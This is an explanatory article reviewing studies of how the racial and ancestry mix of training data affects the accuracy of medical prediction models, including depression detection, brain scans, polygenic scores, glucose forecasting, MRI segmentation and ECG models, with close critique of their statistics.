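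The simplest reading of this result is that a model learns nearly the same thing about fluid around the lungs from X-rays of White and non-White patients. This is compatible with the near-perfect detection of race from chest X-rays in Jones and Glocker's work. A network trained to detect race can combine many faint clues that are of little use for finding fluid. Even a model that could separate the groups perfectly would gain nothing from doing so if fluid looked the same in both.

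That reading may not hold for health AI in general, because it rests on one diagnosis, and the skin experiments, where pigment might matter, did not compare racial groups or skin tones. The pre-training data also included both groups, so a model fine-tuned with a 0% share of one group had still been trained on data from that group. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the effects of group share across all the divisions were roughly ten times as large as with last-layer fine-tuning. Alloula and colleagues also note that "non-White" is a coarse category, and that a zero slope for it does not rule out an effect for a narrower group within it.

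## Training on one racial group and testing on another

To imitate single-group recruitment, researchers can train one model on people from group A and another on the same number of people from group B, then test both models on both groups. Comparing the two models on the same test group shows whether training on that group's own data improved the results. One model's results on the two groups can't show this, because one group may be harder to predict regardless of the training data. The training samples must be the same size because a larger sample would usually improve a model regardless of who was in it.

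Studies of Facebook posts, brain scans and chromosome measurements have used this design with Black and White Americans. Many more studies have tested whether polygenic scores developed in one genetic ancestry group work in others.

### Depression in Facebook posts

Many studies have found that people with more severe depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether this pattern holds for Black as well as White Americans, and whether a model trained on one group's language works for the other.

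Participants shared their Facebook status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depression symptoms. Only 438 of the 2,121 people who had written enough text were Black. The researchers matched Black and White participants on gender and age band, which left 868 people, half from each group. The two groups had written similar amounts of text, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black users and 14,300 for White users.

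The models used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the slopes towards zero so that chance patterns have less influence. Their inputs were counts of words and short phrases, 102 word categories and 2,000 topics. The researchers also tried a second set of inputs from BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and reported depression scores:

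| Inputs | Training group | Correlation in White users | Correlation in Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | White | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words and topics | Black | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT | White | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Training on users of the same race nearly doubled the correlation for White users. For Black users, it made no difference with words and topics and slightly worsened the BERT result. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that a linear prediction accounts for. By that measure, the best model accounted for 15% of the variation among White users, while every model accounted for less than 2% among Black users.

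With 434 people in each group, chance alone can move a correlation this small by about 0.09 in either direction. The difference between 0.392 and 0.126 is much too large to be due to chance, but the data can't rule out that training a model on Black users would make it modestly better for them.

Consistent with these results, use of "I" rose with depression severity among White users but not among Black users, who used it more overall. Its use varied by a similar amount in both groups, so a lack of variation among Black users doesn't explain the difference. In the whole sample, 23 topics expressing negative emotion were related to depression, but five of them, including self-criticism and despair, were related to severity only among White users.

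Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black users' language, or may show in features the study did not examine, such as tone of voice or speech rate. In Otto's (2024) article, *Depression in Black people goes unnoticed by AI models*, Rai adds that a model may need more data to learn the patterns in Black users, or that stigma may keep people from showing signs of depression on social media.

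The first suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are public and that many people hide mental illness in public. Private messages or therapy sessions might give a different result. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objects that the researchers used the numbers BERT produced as fixed inputs, when fine-tuning the whole model usually works better. Neither letter includes new data, but both give good reasons to limit the conclusion to these posts and methods.

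A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the same number of White users was enough to train a much better model for White users. It could still contribute, since a weaker pattern takes more people to learn. Label bias looks less likely because, according to the paper's supplement, earlier studies found that the PHQ-9 measures depression the same way across racial groups.

Wang points out that the model trained on Black users did better on White users than on Black users, which none of the explanations in the paper seems to account for. The same words may signal depression in both groups, but much more weakly in Black users. A model trained on Black users would then learn a noisy version of the shared pattern, which would predict better in White users because the pattern is stronger there. The difference between 0.204 and 0.126 is also small enough to be due to chance. The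 BERT results show a difference in the same direction, but they come from the same 868 people, so they are not independent confirmation.

The paper overstates the effect of matching when it says the design ruled out other variables. The researchers matched only on age and gender, so the two groups may have differed in income, education or region. If one of these explains part of the gap, recruiting by race alone would be a poor way to fix it.

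Later results from other language-based tools don't show a consistent disadvantage for Black people. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions of depressed and non-depressed people whom a model classifies correctly. A large language model with one worked example in its prompt scored 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. African Americans had the highest score in all nine combinations of prompt and number of examples. In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024), accuracy was lowest for Hispanic participants. Neither study trained a separate model on each group, so neither shows whether training on a group's own data would help.

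*Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (2025) also found that a combined speech and language score was related to some groups of symptoms differently in White participants than in everyone else, but it found no such difference for hallucinations, suspiciousness or disordered thought. The Facebook finding still needs to be repeated in a larger study. In August 2026, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* still described it as "emerging evidence".

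### Behaviour predicted from brain scans

In an earlier study of brain scans, training models on African Americans did improve predictions for African Americans, but not enough to close the gap. *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which recruited children aged 9 to 11 across the United States. After exclusions, the sample had 5,351 children, including 2,999 White and 635 African American children.

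The children lay in a scanner with no task to do while it recorded activity in 419 brain regions. For each of the 87,571 pairs of regions, the researchers calculated how closely their activity rose and fell together. The model predicts a new child's score roughly as a weighted average of the training children's scores, with the most weight on children whose scans are most similar to the new child's. The researchers used it to predict 36 measures, including scores on memory and reading tests and on questionnaires about mood, impulsiveness and behaviour.

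To compare accuracy fairly, Li and colleagues tested the models on matched pairs. At each study site, they paired African American children with White children of similar age, gender, head size, parental education and movement in the scanner. They also matched the children on the score being predicted, so that a gap in accuracy could not arise simply because one group scored lower. They dropped the children who were hardest to match, which left 192 to 301 pairs, depending on the measure.

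Each comparison therefore included fewer than half of the 635 African American children. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of matching tends to remove the least educated African American participants and the most educated White ones. The gaps they measured apply to African American children who closely resembled their White peers, and could be larger or smaller among the other African American children.

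Their main accuracy measure is the predictive coefficient of determination:

accuracy in a group = 1 − (mean squared error in that group ÷ variance of scores in the training data)

Accuracy is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone. If the scores have a variance of 100 and the mean squared error is 90, the accuracy is 0.10. Both groups' errors are divided by the same variance, so the group with the larger mean squared error always has the lower accuracy.

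The researchers trained one model on African American children, one on the same number of White children, and one on a balanced set. The table shows how many of the 36 measures each model predicted significantly better in one group than in the other:

| Training data | Better in White children | Better in African American children | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
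| Balanced | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| African American only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

The accuracy gap narrowed as the share of African American children in the training data rose, but even a model trained only on African American children's scans predicted half of the measures better in White children. Training on African American children improved accuracy for that group on several measures, including picture vocabulary, where the gap disappeared, and working memory, where it remained. For short-delay recall, a memory test, the advantage switched from White to African American children. Fluid cognition showed no significant gap after White-only training, but an advantage for White children after African American-only training.

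These counts show the direction of each gap but not its size, and many of the measures were barely predictable. When the researchers trained a model on the whole dataset, only 10 of the 36 measures passed their tests of predictability, which included a correlation above 0.15 between predicted and true scores. For most of the other measures, the table compares two poor predictions. Of those 10 that passed, the model predicted four significantly better in White children and one significantly better in African American children.

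The training sets also differed in size, which complicates the comparison. The balanced set appears to have combined the two single-group samples, which would make it twice as large as either. The full dataset was about four times the size of the balanced set but only 12% African American. It left gaps of similar extent to the balanced set, with better results for White children on 20 measures and for African American children on 5.

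### Why correlation sometimes gave a different answer

Correlation measures whether predicted and true scores rise and fall together, so it ignores an error that is the same for everyone. Suppose three children score 10, 12 and 14, and a model predicts 15, 17 and 19. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is 5 points too high. The coefficient of determination would include that error.

For five of the 36 measures in the ABCD data, predictions were more accurate for one group by the coefficient of determination and for the other by correlation. For three of these five (mania, the severity of psychosis-like symptoms and a questionnaire score for drive), the model overestimated scores by a larger margin for African American children. Unequal variation in the true scores can also make the two metrics disagree. *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures,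 and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models* (2026) has since examined this possibility in 4,736 ABCD participants.

A consistent error of this kind could do harm in a clinic. The full-dataset model overestimated social problems and rule-breaking more for African American children than for White children, and both can contribute to a psychiatric diagnosis. Correlation alone would not reveal this overestimation. However, Li and colleagues found that changing the training group had the same overall effect when they used correlation as the measure.

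The researchers offer several reasons why training on a group's own data didn't close the gap. Software aligns each child's scan to a standard brain template, and the common templates come mostly from people of European descent. The map used to divide the brain into regions also came from a mostly White sample. Some of the behavioural tests may not measure the same thing in every group, and the models lacked data on family or neighbourhood circumstances that may matter too. Changing the training group would fix none of these problems. The researchers didn't test any of these explanations, and they warn against reading the results as evidence of biological differences between the groups.

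The adult dataset in the same paper included 948 people, of whom 721 were White and 129 were African American. A model trained on everyone predicted 42 of 51 measures significantly better in White adults and none better in African American adults. The researchers couldn't test whether training a model only on African Americans would help, because 129 people were too few to train a reliable one.

### Breast cancer risk from chromosome measurements

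Fatapour and Brody (2025), in *Improved breast cancer risk prediction using chromosomal-scale length variation*, used data from All of Us, an NIH programme building a large and diverse health database. They had genetic data for 4,533 women with breast cancer, of whom 3,342 were White and 440 Black, and for 44,518 women who had never had cancer. They divided each of the 22 non-sex chromosomes into quarters and averaged, for each quarter, the strength of a laboratory signal that indicates extra or missing DNA. This reduced each woman's genome to 88 numbers.

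A model trained on all groups together had an AUC of 0.70. Race may account for some of its improvement over typical polygenic scores for breast cancer, which reach about 0.60. White women made up 74% of the cases and fewer than 40% of the women without cancer, and the researchers matched the two sets on age but not on race. If the proportions were 74% and 40%, a test that only identified whether a woman was White would have an AUC of 0.67. Matching on age may have narrowed the difference in the share of White women, and the study does not establish how well race can be predicted from the 88 numbers. Still, the AUC for Black women was only about 0.57.

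The cross-training experiment avoids this problem because each model learned to distinguish women with cancer from those without it within a single racial group. Fatapour and Brody trained one model on White women and another on an equal number of Black women. The White-trained model did significantly better on White women, but there was no significant difference between the two models on Black women.

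This is the same pattern as in the Facebook study, but there were too few Black women for a firm conclusion. The researchers trained on 80% of each group and tested on the rest, so the Black-trained model's own-group test included only about 88 women with cancer. With the study's ratio of two cases to three controls, an AUC of 0.57 from a test that size has a margin of error of about 0.08. Repeating the process five times reduced the uncertainty only partly, because every repeat drew on the same 440 cases. The researchers could easily have missed a real benefit of a few hundredths of AUC.

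Larger studies of conventional polygenic scores suggest a modest benefit for Black women. Fatapour and Brody cite a score developed from 18,034 breast cancer cases in women of African ancestry, about 41 times as many as they had. Its AUC was 0.60, while a score developed from about 94,000 cases reached 0.63 for women of European ancestry. These scores use different inputs from the 88 chromosome measurements, so we can't infer from them how much the new method would have gained from more Black participants.

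### Polygenic scores and genetic distance

The weights in a polygenic score come from genome-wide association studies, which test many DNA variants to see which are more common in people with a disease or trait. Most of these studies have recruited from a single ancestry group. *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations* reviewed polygenic score studies from 2008 to 2017 and found that 67% included only people of European ancestry and another 19% included only people of East Asian ancestry. Only 3.8% studied African, Hispanic or Indigenous groups.

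A score usually becomes less accurate as people's genetic distance from the original sample grows. One reason is that an association study often identifies a marker near the variant that affects the disease, rather than the variant itself. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so the marker and the variant are correlated, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. These correlations differ between populations with different histories. With one marker and one causal variant, the marker captures a share of the variant's effect equal to the square of their correlation. If the correlation is 0.9 in the population studied and 0.5 in another, that share falls from 81% to 25%.

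How common a variant is also differs between populations. A variant with frequency p contributes variation in proportion to 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 when p is 30% but 0.039 when p is 2%. A variant that is common in one population can therefore explain less than a tenth as much variation in another, even if it has the same effect on each person who carries it. A European study of any realistic size will also miss variants that are common in West Africa but almost absent in Europe.

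Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, calculated that differences in linkage and frequency explain 70% to 80% of the accuracy that European-based scores lose in people of African ancestry, for traits such as BMI and type 2 diabetes. Later work extends this to more traits and groups. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) covers 52 health-related, behavioural and social traits:

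| Genetic ancestry | Predictive power of European-trained scores, relative to Europeans | Share of the loss due to linkage and frequency |
|---|---|---|
| African | 24% | 82% |
| East Asian | 37% | 34% |
| South Asian | 51% | 25% |

For people of African ancestry, differences in genetic linkage and variant frequency explain most of the loss of accuracy, and studies of the right populations could address this. These differences explain much less of the loss in the two Asian groups, so most of it must have other causes, perhaps different environments or variants whose effects differ between populations. Scores for traits closer to basic biology transferred better than scores for behavioural and social traits.

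Many geneticists now measure a person's genetic distance from the original sample on a continuous scale, because a label such as "European" covers a wide range of ancestry. According to the review *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations* (2026), Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* that polygenic scores become less accurate as this distance grows, even among people who share a label.

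Two other 2026 studies seem at first to disagree about how much genetic distance matters. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* divided All of Us participants into 20 equal-sized bins by genetic distance. The accuracy of a European-based score for whether someone starts smoking fell very steadily as distance increased (correlation −0.96). For the equivalent score from African-ancestry data, the correlation was only −0.33. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, by contrast, reports that distance only weakly predicts a score's accuracy for an individual, and that socioeconomic measures predict it about as well.

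Both findings can be true because averaging over everyone in a bin removes most of the variation between individuals. The averages can decline smoothly even when people at the same genetic distance differ widely. Genetic distance is therefore useful for predicting how a score will perform in a population, but much less useful for deciding whether to trust the score for one patient.

The pattern also depends on the trait and the measure. In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, accuracy for several immunity-related traits fell almost to zero even at intermediate distances, possibly because the variants behind them change quickly as populations evolve. For type 2 diabetes, as distance increased, the share of flagged people who had the disease stayed roughly constant, and the share of people with the disease who were flagged rose.

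### Why ancestry-matched data are not the same as race-matched data

In genetics, training on data from the same group has a clear benefit when groups are defined by ancestry. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* compares polygenic scores in simulations across Africa and in data from South Africa, Uganda and the United Kingdom. Accuracy improved more when the original study had enrolled people of matching ancestry. Adding more diverse studies to European ones helped most for haemoglobin concentration and white blood cell count, because some variants with large effects on these traits are much more common in people of African ancestry.

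In the same work, accuracy varied as much between different African ancestries as between continental ancestry groups outside Africa, which makes race a poor substitute for ancestry. A Ugandan immigrant and a Black American whose family has lived in Mississippi for two centuries would tick the same box on a US form, but a score trained on people like one of them may work considerably less well for the other. A study that recruits by race will still tend to include more African ancestry than a mostly White study, but investigators have to measure ancestry to know how much of its range they have covered.

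*Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations* warns that modest gains from better methods may not be clinically meaningful, because the usual loss of accuracy between groups is so large.

### When a group's own data help, and what small samples leave open

Training on a group's own data helps most when those data contain information that the other group's data lack. This is often true in genetics, because linkage patterns and variant frequencies differ between populations, and a study of the relevant population measures them directly. The brain-scan models seem to have benefited in a similar way. Models trained on African American children and on White children learned noticeably different relationships between brain activity and behaviour, and each child's scan supplied the information needed to use them. The weak results for Black Facebook users may instead come from noise,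 in the sense used earlier, which own-group data cannot reduce.

The Facebook, brain-scan and breast cancer studies can't fully separate these situations, because each trained its single-group models at only one sample size. A poor result could mean that the inputs contain little information, or that they contain a weak pattern which a few hundred people are too few to reveal. An approximation that geneticists use for polygenic scores gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

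expected squared correlation = s² / (s + M/N)

Here s is the share of the variation that the inputs could explain with unlimited training data, N is the number of people in the training sample, and M is the effective number of independent inputs. The formula assumes that many inputs each have a small effect, which is reasonable for word counts.

In the Facebook study, N was about 347, or four-fifths of 434. If posts could explain 30% of the variation in depression scores among White users, the observed correlation of 0.392 would imply that M is about 100. With the same M, the correlation of 0.126 among Black users would imply that their posts could explain about 7.6% of the variation. Unlimited data would then raise the correlation for Black users to about 0.28, more than twice the observed value, but would raise it to 0.55 for White users.

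The 30% is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Starting from 20% gives a limit of about 0.20 for Black users, and starting from 50% gives about 0.38. Both are roughly half the corresponding limit for White users. On these assumptions, recruiting more Black users would improve the model considerably but still leave a large gap. Even reaching a correlation of 0.2 in the 30% case would require about 1,460 Black users in the training sample, more than four times as many as the study had.

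Even these figures are uncertain, because the true value behind the estimate of 0.126 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.22. If it is near 0.03, Black users' posts would contain almost no information about depression for a larger study to detect. If it is near 0.22, their posts would contain perhaps half as much information about depression as White users' posts, and a larger study could produce a far better model.

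## Changing the racial mix of the training data step by step

Most developers work with mixed data, so they need to know whether a model would serve Black patients better if those patients' share of the data rose from, say, 10% to 30%. They can't learn this from experiments that train on a single racial group, because those test only the two extremes. Some researchers have therefore raised one group's share of a fixed-size sample from 0% to 100% in steps, a design similar to that of the chest X-ray experiments described earlier.

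When the sample size is fixed, each Black participant added to the training sample replaces a White one. If accuracy for Black patients stays flat as the share of Black participants rises, Black and White participants are about equally useful for training. Enrolling more people of either race might still improve accuracy.

### Glucose predictions in type 1 diabetes

Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, used 11 racial mixes of training data. Their data came from an American study that recruited people with type 1 diabetes who identified as non-Hispanic White or non-Hispanic Black. If the race of a participant's parents was known, both parents had to belong to the same group as the participant. This rule excluded people known to have one Black and one White parent, so the two groups may differ more than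 Black and White patients in an ordinary clinic. The final dataset had 101 White and 104 Black participants.

Participants wore a sensor that recorded their glucose every 15 minutes for up to 12 weeks. A neural network received four readings in a row and predicted the glucose level an hour after the last one. Automated insulin pumps use such forecasts to adjust the dose.

For each participant, the researchers built 11 training sets of 100 other people, raising the White share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They tested the resulting models on the participant's own final week of readings. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual glucose, in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). They also tried three other methods: assuming that glucose would stay the same for an hour, training only on the participant's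 own earlier readings, and transfer learning, here fine-tuning each 100-person model on those earlier readings.

| Method | Error in White participants (mmol/L) | Error in Black participants (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Own earlier readings only | 2.54 | 2.63 |
| 100 Black people | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| 50 Black and 50 White people | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 100 White people | 2.01 | 2.06 |
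| 100 Black people, then fine-tuning | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 100 White people, then fine-tuning | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Moving from all-Black to all-White training data lowered the error by 0.03 for White participants and raised it by 0.01 for Black participants. Neither change was statistically significant, but the 0.04 difference between them was (p = 0.02, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.08). The paper's text gives the change for White participants as 0.003, but that is the change for each 10-point step.

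Fine-tuning halved the difference from 0.04 to 0.02, which was no longer statistically significant. Thomsen and colleagues write that the difference disappeared, but the confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.05) still includes 0.04.

Other factors mattered far more than the racial mix. Before fine-tuning, the error was 0.48 mmol/L higher for children than for adults, 12 times the racial difference. Training on 100 other people's readings instead of the participant's own cut the error for Black participants by almost 0.6 mmol/L, regardless of the other people's race.

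Age may explain the small racial effect. Children made up 49% of the White participants but 32% of the Black participants, so raising the White share of a training set usually raised its share of children. The analysis adjusted for the age of the person tested but not for the ages in the training set. If training on more children improves predictions for children, the White participants would benefit more, and this would look like a benefit of matching by race.

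The 2,255 training sets also overlapped heavily. For every White participant, the all-White training set was the other 100 White people in the study, so the experiment shows only what happened with these particular people. A new sample of 100 might easily shift the result by a few hundredths.

### Outlining the prostate and the heart on MRI scans

Segmentation means marking the outline of an organ on a scan, which doctors need for planning radiotherapy or measuring how well a heart pumps. Researchers usually score a model's outline against an expert's with the Dice coefficient:

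Dice = 2 × area in both outlines ÷ (area of the model's outline + area of the expert's outline)

The score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. If both outlines cover 100 pixels and share 95 of them, the score is 0.95.

*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* varied the share of Black patients in the training data in steps of 25 percentage points. Each model was trained on only 24 patients, all scanned at one site on the same type of scanner. The researchers rotated patients between training and testing so that all 32 matched pairs could be used for testing.

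Both groups had their best results when the training data were half Black and half White. The only significant gap in Dice scores between the groups appeared with all-White training, where scores were about 0.02 higher for White patients (p = 0.03). The researchers compared the groups under five mixes without correcting for the number of tests. With five independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The usual correction would require a p-value below 0.01, so the gap would no longer be significant.

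In a second analysis that combined all five mixes, the gap narrowed by about 0.006 for each 25-point rise in the Black share of the training data (p = 0.04), almost entirely because scores for Black patients improved. This is somewhat better evidence than the single comparison because it uses the whole trend, but it comes from the same 64 men. The test for each mix also ignored the pairing of patients, which may have made a real gap harder to detect.

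The researchers then trained a model on public scans from 385 men of unknown race. It did at least as well for Black patients (median Dice score 0.87) as for White patients (0.85). The larger and more varied dataset may have removed the problem, but nobody can check whether its racial mix contributed.

Heart scans gave a larger effect. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic study of race and sex bias in CNN-based cardiac MR segmentation*, trained models on 176 healthy volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 84 others. One experiment mixed Black and White volunteers and another mixed Asian and White volunteers. These are the median Dice scores for four of the five mixes:

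| Share of Black or Asian volunteers in training | Black | White (Black–White mix) | Asian | White (Asian–White mix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.974 | 0.913 |

Replacing 44 of the 176 White volunteers with Black volunteers raised the score for Black volunteers by 0.032, while replacing the remaining 132 added only 0.014. Scores for White volunteers barely fell when their share of the training data went from 100% to 50%, but dropped when it reached zero. For this task, including a modest number of people from each group is much better than leaving a group out, and exact balance matters less.

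Even with a 50/50 mix, the models were more accurate on Black and Asian volunteers than on White ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that White volunteers' hearts vary more in shape and are therefore harder to outline. Age may also contribute, because the White volunteers in the full dataset were on average four to six years older than the others.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study of what caused the racial effect. The researchers matched 218 Black and 218 White volunteers on age and sex and trained a network to tell the groups apart. It was right 96% of the time with whole images and 91% with the heart blurred out, but only 55% with images cropped tightly around the heart, which is close to guessing. The network was mostly responding to fat under the skin and to image artefacts (distortions created during scanning).

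Training the segmentation model on cropped images reduced the racial bias but did not remove it. Much of the benefit of a mixed training set may therefore have come from a wider range of bodies and artefacts in the images, rather than from differences between hearts. If so, a developer might get part of that benefit by recruiting people with a wider range of body sizes, though the study didn't test this.

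### Statistically detectable effects and effects that would change care

A statistical test compares the size of an effect with the uncertainty in its estimate, so even a very small effect can be statistically significant if the uncertainty is small enough. Thomsen and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.04 mmol/L because they tested all 11 mixes on every participant. Comparing each person's results across the mixes removed most of the influence of differences between individuals, which were large, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 mmol/L.

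To judge whether the effect would change care, Thomsen and colleagues used a surveillance error grid, which rates each error by the harm that decisions based on the prediction could cause at that glucose level. Between 72% and 75% of the 100-person models' predictions carried no risk, and another 22% to 25% carried a slight risk. Across the 11 racial mixes, these percentages changed by at most one point, or about seven of the 672 readings in a week. The researchers conclude that the racial difference may be too small to cause clinical inequalities.

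The grid is better evidence for this than the small change in root mean squared error, because adding a consistent error barely changes that measure when errors are already large. Suppose a model's errors average zero and its root mean squared error is 2.01 mmol/L. Raising every prediction by 0.35 mmol/L would increase it only to √(2.01² + 0.35²) = 2.04 mmol/L. An overestimate of that size could matter for someone whose glucose is close to dangerously low, because a pump might fail to reduce their insulin. Black participants typically spent 11% of the time below the target range, compared with 6% for White participants, so it would be useful to know the error at low readings separately.

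The heart scans had much clearer statistical effects than the glucose data, yet these did not carry over to the measurements that doctors use. Raising the Black or Asian share from 0% to 25% improved that group's Dice score with a p-value below 0.0001. But Lee and colleagues found no clear racial pattern in the errors for ejection fraction, the share of blood that a chamber pumps out with each beat:

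ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after contraction) ÷ volume when full

Errors in the outline can cancel out in this formula. If the true volumes are 150 ml and 60 ml, the ejection fraction is 60%. A model that overestimates both by 5%, at 157.5 ml and 63 ml, still gets 60%. The largest racial differences in Dice scores were also in the heart muscle, whereas ejection fraction depends on the volume of blood inside the chamber. A doctor who used the same outlines to measure muscle thickness might find a difference that does not show up in the ejection fraction.

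A result that is not statistically significant can still matter to patients. The prostate study had too few men to rule out a gap of 0.02 in Dice score. An average gap of that size could come from a small error in every patient or a serious one in a few. One Black patient's outline was noticeably worse than that of the patient he was matched with. In radiotherapy, a single bad outline could direct radiation at healthy tissue if nobody corrected it.

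### Electrocardiogram models trained on White patients

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues (2020) examined a network that detects a low ejection fraction from ECGs. Its developers had trained it on 44,959 patients, 96.2% of them non-Hispanic White. In a separate test set, its AUC was 0.931 for White patients, 0.937 for Black and Hispanic patients, 0.938 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 0.961 for Asian patients. The version mentioned earlier, trained only on White patients, had an AUC of at least 0.930 in every group.

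ECGs do differ between racial groups, since a second network could identify Black patients from them with an AUC of 0.84. But the signs of a weak heart were apparently similar enough across groups for the first network to recognise them. The result is less precise than it looks because the test set included only 651 Black and 223 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, compared with 44,524 White patients.

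Noseworthy and colleagues did not train a comparison model on patients of other races, so they couldn't tell whether such a model would have done even better for those patients. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*. They pre-trained a network on 983,200 ECGs, then fine-tuned it on White patients only, non-White patients only or a roughly even mix, using the same number of ECGs each time.

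These results do not suggest that White-only fine-tuning harmed Black patients. Their AUC was 0.925 after White-only fine-tuning, 0.908 after non-White fine-tuning and 0.916 after mixed fine-tuning. For White patients, the AUC ranged only from 0.907 to 0.910. At the cut-offs the researchers used, the White-only model detected 86% of Black patients with a weak heart, and the non-White model detected 84%.

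The comparison is less direct than it sounds because Black patients made up only about 12% of the non-White patients in the test set. If the training data were similar, even the non-White model learned mostly from patients who weren't Black. All three models also used the same pre-training data. The AUCs varied more on outside data from a New York hospital, ranging from 0.822 to 0.917 across the combinations of training and test groups. Hsieh and colleagues caution that similar AUCs don't guarantee similar calibration, and that their finding may not apply to other heart conditions.

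Models for some other heart conditions have also worked across populations. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* reports that models for leaky heart valves, trained on East Asian patients, stayed accurate in an American population, with no difference between ethnic subgroups. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* reports that a model for a narrowed heart valve, developed mainly on White patients at the Mayo Clinic, had an AUC of 0.85 in an Asian cohort, similar to its original result.

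Not every model performs so well on data from other hospitals. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes a comparison of models trained at different hospitals to detect a weak heart. On outside data, the AUC of a model from Massachusetts General Hospital fell only from 0.914 to 0.905, while the AUC of a model from Keio University Hospital in Japan fell from 0.914 to 0.856. These hospitals differ in many ways besides race, so the comparison doesn't show that race caused the larger drop.

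The clearest racial gap in an ECG model appeared only when researchers looked at race and age together. In *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict which Stanford patients would develop heart failure within five years. The AUC was 0.77 to 0.79 for each of the four largest racial and ethnic groups, but among patients aged 40 or under it was 0.69 for Black patients and 0.80 to 0.82 for the other three groups. The gap was largest among women. Hsieh and colleagues' main results cover race and sex separately, so they might not show a gap like this one.

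Training on equal numbers from each group did not close the gap, and neither did training on each group separately. Black patients made up only 4% of the data, so equalising the groups meant discarding most of the other patients. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better balance from that of a smaller sample. They also point out that some healthy Black women have ECG patterns that doctors normally take as signs of disease in White patients.

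Label bias may contribute too. Noseworthy and Hsieh used ejection fraction, which an ultrasound scan measures directly, as their outcome. Kaur and colleagues had to rely on whether a doctor had diagnosed heart failure, and they cite evidence that doctors may miss it more often in Black patients and in women.

### Rebalancing data on postpartum depression

Ma, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*, also found a gap that rebalancing did not remove. They predicted depression in the year after childbirth from the records of a North Carolina hospital, and built a second model from a national survey of new mothers. To even out the groups, they discarded women at random until each group was the same size. The table gives the AUCs before and after:

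| Data | Hispanic | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, all women | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.722 |
| Hospital, 1,200 from each group | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Survey, all women | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Survey, 6,000 from each group | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.714 |

In the hospital data, the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. In the survey, the model did significantly worse for Hispanic and Black women than for White women. Rebalancing didn't improve predictions for any group. It cut the gap between Hispanic and White women from 0.036 to 0.017 only because accuracy for White women fell.

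Unlike the step-by-step experiments, this one changed the sample size, cutting the survey data from about 47,600 women to 18,000. Most of those removed were White. Accuracy for Hispanic women barely changed, which suggests that the White majority had not made the model much less accurate for them. But the better balance may have helped them while the loss of data hurt them by a similar amount. The number of Hispanic women also fell slightly, so this experiment doesn't show whether enrolling more of them would help.

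The reported p-values make the remaining gaps look more certain than they are. Ma and colleagues split the data at random 50 times and treated the results as 50 independent samples, although the splits reused the same women. A rough calculation that counts each woman once gives a margin of error of about 0.03 for the gap between Hispanic and White women after rebalancing. That gap, 0.017, could be due to chance, but the 0.037 gap between Black and White women probably isn't.

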